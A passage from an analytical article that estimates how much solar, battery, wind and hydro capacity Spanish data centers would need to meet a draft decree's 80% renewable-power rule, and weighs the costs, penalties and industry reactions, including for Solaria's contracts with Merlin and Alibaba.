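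The panels would cost much more than the batteries. If a megawatt of solar costs about €500,000 to build, 1,700 MW would cost €850 million. The panels would produce 3.4 million MWh a year, almost twice what the data center would consume. Solaria would have to sell the excess, mostly at midday in spring and summer, when prices are lowest.

Even this system would fail in bad weather. If output fell to a third of the December average, the panels would produce about 1,400 MWh a day, while the data center would need 3,840 MWh. Three such days would require more than 7,000 MWh from storage, about three times what the batteries could deliver even if they started full. It would not be sensible for any supplier to build enough solar and batteries to cover every hour of every winter.

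### If the 80% applies to the whole year

The yearly reading is much less demanding. A rough month-by-month estimate, with daily output rising from 2.5 MWh per megawatt in December to a little over 8 MWh in July, gives these results for a constant 200 MW:

| Solar panels | Batteries | Yearly consumption covered hour by hour | Reaches 80% on an average December day? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 MW | None | About 40% | No |
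| 700 MW | 2,600 MWh | About 70% | No |
| 950 MW | 2,600 MWh | About 80% | No |
| 1,700 MW | 2,600 MWh | Over 90% | Yes |

Batteries raise the yearly share from 40% to 70% without more solar panels. Adding 250 MW of solar then raises it to 80%. The other 750 MW are needed only for the darkest weeks. The wording on the period over which the 80% is measured could therefore be worth several hundred million euros to a solar supplier.

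### Paying for missed hours

The charges make this difference matter less. The hourly matching charge is at most 16 euros per missing MWh, so a data center with 700 MW of panels and no batteries would pay about 11 million euros a year. With 2,600 MWh of batteries, it would pay about 3 million under the yearly reading and about 4 million if each hour counted separately.

Saving 8 million euros a year would not justify batteries that cost 190 million or more. But batteries also earn money in the evening market. If these earned as much per MWh as the same broker expected of Solaria's, the avoided charges would shorten the payback period from seven or eight years to about six. (Larger batteries would probably earn less per MWh, because they would have to sell into cheaper hours too.)

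The extra panels for winter are a much worse investment than batteries. Another 1,000 MW would cost around 500 million euros and save only 3 or 4 million a year in hourly charges, besides any income from surplus midday power. An operator facing only these charges would do best to buy batteries, skip most of the extra panels and pay the charges for the winter hours when it fell short.

Other penalties could change that choice. According to Rueda's *Decreto de centros de datos* (2026), breaches can lead to suspension of access and connection rights for up to three years. If that applies to an ordinary winter shortfall, the extra panels would be much cheaper than a suspension. Otherwise the 80% rule works more like a tax, which an operator can pay instead of complying.

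### The easier rule until 2031

Data centers that agree to automatic power cuts can follow a lighter rule for five years. They must cover 60% of their consumption in peak hours until the end of 2028, then 70% in peak and mid-peak hours until the five years end in late 2031 (Winer, 2026, *Spain will make big data centers prove 80% green power*).

The choice of hours matters even more than the lower percentages. In Spain's existing network tariffs, the winter evening peak runs from 18:00 to 22:00 on working days, and the cheapest period runs from midnight to 8:00. If the decree uses the same hours, a solar supplier would not need to cover the hours after midnight.

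In the 200 MW example, batteries would have to supply 120 MW for four dark hours (480 MWh) under the rule until 2028, and 140 MW for about seven dark hours (roughly 1,000 MWh) from 2029. Charging those batteries and covering the daytime hours in December would take around 450 MW of panels at first and a little under 1,000 MW later. Solaria could plausibly supply this from projects it already plans.

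If Alibaba's data center opened in 2029, the lighter rule would apply for only two or three years, far less than the length of a PPA. Alibaba would have to decide at the start who would pay for the additional supply after 2031.

### The Merlin contracts under the same test

Solaria's two contracts with Merlin together cover 438 MW of data center capacity, 871 MW of solar and 600 MWh of storage, according to The Next Web.

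At their full load of 438 MW, the two sites would use 3.84 million MWh a year. The panels would produce about 1.74 million MWh, or 45% of that, well below 80% even when measured annually. The batteries could run both sites for less than an hour and a half. Without other suppliers, the sites would cover perhaps 40% of their consumption hour by hour, because they could not use or store all the midday power. They would then miss the new generation target by about 1.33 million MWh, at up to 25 euros per MWh, and the hourly target by about 1.54 million MWh, at up to 16 euros per MWh. If both charges apply together, they could total about 58 million euros a year.

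Merlin may still meet the rule, because data centers rarely draw the full capacity of their connection and usually fill up over several years. If the two sites drew an average of 249 MW, or 57% of the maximum, the same panels would cover exactly 80% of their use over the year. Merlin can also buy wind power from another supplier. But the contracts show that Solaria's standard package alone is not enough for a fully loaded data center, with or without hourly matching.

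The storage fits the lighter rule well. It belongs to the 213 MW site, where supplying 60% of full load for the four evening peak hours takes 511 MWh. In an average December, the site's 426 MW of panels would also produce nearly enough to fill the batteries and cover the morning peak. Solaria and Merlin signed this contract five months before the August draft, so they can hardly have designed it for the decree. They more likely sized the storage for the hours when electricity is most expensive, which the lighter rule also covers.

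### Wind and hydropower

In Spain, wind tends to blow more in winter, when solar output is lowest. If the 200 MW data center had 300 MW of wind turbines that ran at a third of their capacity on average in December, they would supply 100 of the 160 MW it needs. About 640 MW of solar panels could supply the remaining 60 MW. The 300 MW of wind would thus replace more than 1,000 MW of solar.

Adding wind would reduce the battery capacity needed much less if the 80% rule applied to every hour than if it applied to the year as a whole. On a still night the turbines might produce 15 MW, and the batteries would have to supply almost as much as they would without wind. Under a yearly rule, a few still nights would hardly matter, so the supplier could choose smaller batteries.

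Solaria's planned 500 MW of wind would produce about 1.25 million MWh a year, assuming the equivalent of 2,500 hours at full output. That is almost enough to bring the two Merlin sites to 80% on an annual count at full load, but the same turbines could not also serve Alibaba. A solar company that wants several large data center customers in Spain needs more wind than Solaria has planned, or a partner that has it.

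Hydropower would be the ideal supplement because a dam can hold water during the day and release it after dark. But Spain has few good sites left for large dams, so a rule restricted to new plants nearly excludes it. Pumped storage, which uses surplus power to pump water uphill, could serve as a very large battery, but it usually takes many years to build. A data center due in 2029 could not rely on a project that starts now.

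The consultancy AleaSoft similarly expects buyers to struggle to meet the hourly rule with a solar PPA alone, and it recommends combining solar, wind, storage and some purchases at market prices. AleaSoft sells energy forecasts and advice, so it benefits if such contracts become complicated, but the arithmetic supports its conclusion here.

### Flexible computing

A data center can also change when it uses power. Training an AI model or processing a large archive can often wait a few hours, while chatbot users expect an immediate answer. *Spatio-temporal load shifting for truly clean computing* (2024) reports that Google already reschedules flexible jobs at its data centers based on forecasts of the next day's carbon emissions. The paper models a company that can also move jobs between data centers with different wind and sun patterns. In the model, each additional percentage point of flexible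 load lowered the cost of 100% hourly matching by about 1.3 euros per MWh. The saving would probably be smaller at 80%, because the last few percent are the most expensive to cover.

In the 200 MW example, moving a fifth of the night's work to the daytime would reduce the energy the batteries must supply from 2,320 to about 1,860 MWh. At Solaria's purchase price for batteries, that would save roughly 35 million euros. But the work can move to midday only if the data center has chips and a grid connection that it leaves partly unused at night.

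Citigroup's estimate for Alibaba implies about 900 dollars of revenue for each MWh used for AI computing, so postponing work and leaving chips idle would lose the company far more than the 16 euros it would owe for using electricity that doesn't meet the rule. Shifting work makes sense mainly for sites with spare capacity, or for a few hours a year when the grid is under strain. Agora Energiewende, a German energy think tank, recommends clearer price signals to encourage flexible operation, but they would have to be very strong to influence a company that is short of computing power.

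### What modeling studies found

Researchers who modeled hourly matching in European countries found that companies could cover 90 to 95% of their consumption with carbon-free power for only a small extra cost. The cost rose quickly above 95%, unless the buyer had access to long-duration storage or to clean plants that could run at any time. Spain's 80% is below that range, but a data center there would find it considerably harder to reach if it could use only new renewables under its own contracts. Such studies usually let companies combine wind and solar freely and count the clean part of ordinary grid power, including nuclear.

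pv magazine's *Renewables powered data centers feasible with sevenfold solar and wind overbuild* (2026) gives an idea of the upper end. It reports on a Nordic study that modeled round-the-clock renewable supply, which needed a sevenfold excess of solar and wind capacity. The researchers still found costs comparable to nuclear power. Central Spain has much sunnier winters than the Nordic countries, and the Spanish target is lower. The all-solar example still needs panels with 8.5 times the data center's load, which shows how much more capacity a supplier needs without wind.

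PyPSA Labs calculated that connecting 4,000 MW of data centers in Spain with no hourly requirement would raise the country's electricity price by almost 8 euros, according to El Plural's *El decreto que exige energía limpia a los centros de datos* (2026). The newspaper puts the total increase at 2 billion euros, which matches 8 euros per MWh on Spain's yearly consumption of about 250 million MWh.

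The study covers about as much capacity as the government's AI strategy would need from the grid. It estimates a cost of 2 billion euros, well under half of the 5 billion that the government used to justify the decree. The 2 billion is still about 57 euros for each MWh that 4,000 MW of data centers would use in a year at full load, while the decree's two charges total at most 33 euros per MWh consumed. If the model is right, a data center that ignored the renewable rule would pay less in charges than it cost other consumers. Much of the extra money those consumers paid would go to the owners of existing power plants, including Solaria, and not to buying gas.

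### Should each data center balance its own supply?

Spain's renewable energy companies stand to gain from the rule, but their associations asked the government to soften the August draft. The solar association UNEF accepted the 80% target but wanted a gradual start and more storage, according to H.M.'s *Energía renovable en centros de datos* (2026). The wind association asked for more flexibility to avoid extra costs, too much storage and grid imbalances, according to Diario Sabemos' *Los centros de datos quieren electricidad verde* (2026).

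The worry about too much storage is reasonable. On a windy night, Spain may have more clean power than it can use. A data center with a solar contract would still have to discharge its batteries to meet the hourly rule, even though saving that energy for a calm evening would help the grid more. Companies that each balance their own supply also need more equipment in total than a grid that balances them all together. Rodríguez Rodríguez adds that the draft treated data centers worse than other consumers with the same pattern of use, and calls its renewable requirement disproportionate.

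The argument for the rule is that annual matching gives nobody a reason to build clean supply for the night. Solar developers would keep adding midday power, which Spain already has in excess, and gas plants would serve the data centers after dark. An hourly rule would encourage the customer to pay for wind and batteries. The lighter rule for 2026 to 2031 may do this better, because it focuses on the expensive hours when clean power is scarce and ignores the hours after midnight.

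Battery companies have been less critical of the rule. El Español's *Las baterías se frotan las manos con el RD* (2026) quotes a prediction that the 40 GW of batteries already waiting for a connection would have to multiply. The prediction looks exaggerated. If all 15 GW of data centers with permits were built and relied on solar alone, covering 80% of a December night would take about 174,000 MWh. With four hours of storage, the 40 GW of batteries would hold 160,000 MWh, nearly that much. The 4 GW in the AI strategy would need about 46,000 MWh, and wind would reduce that on most nights.
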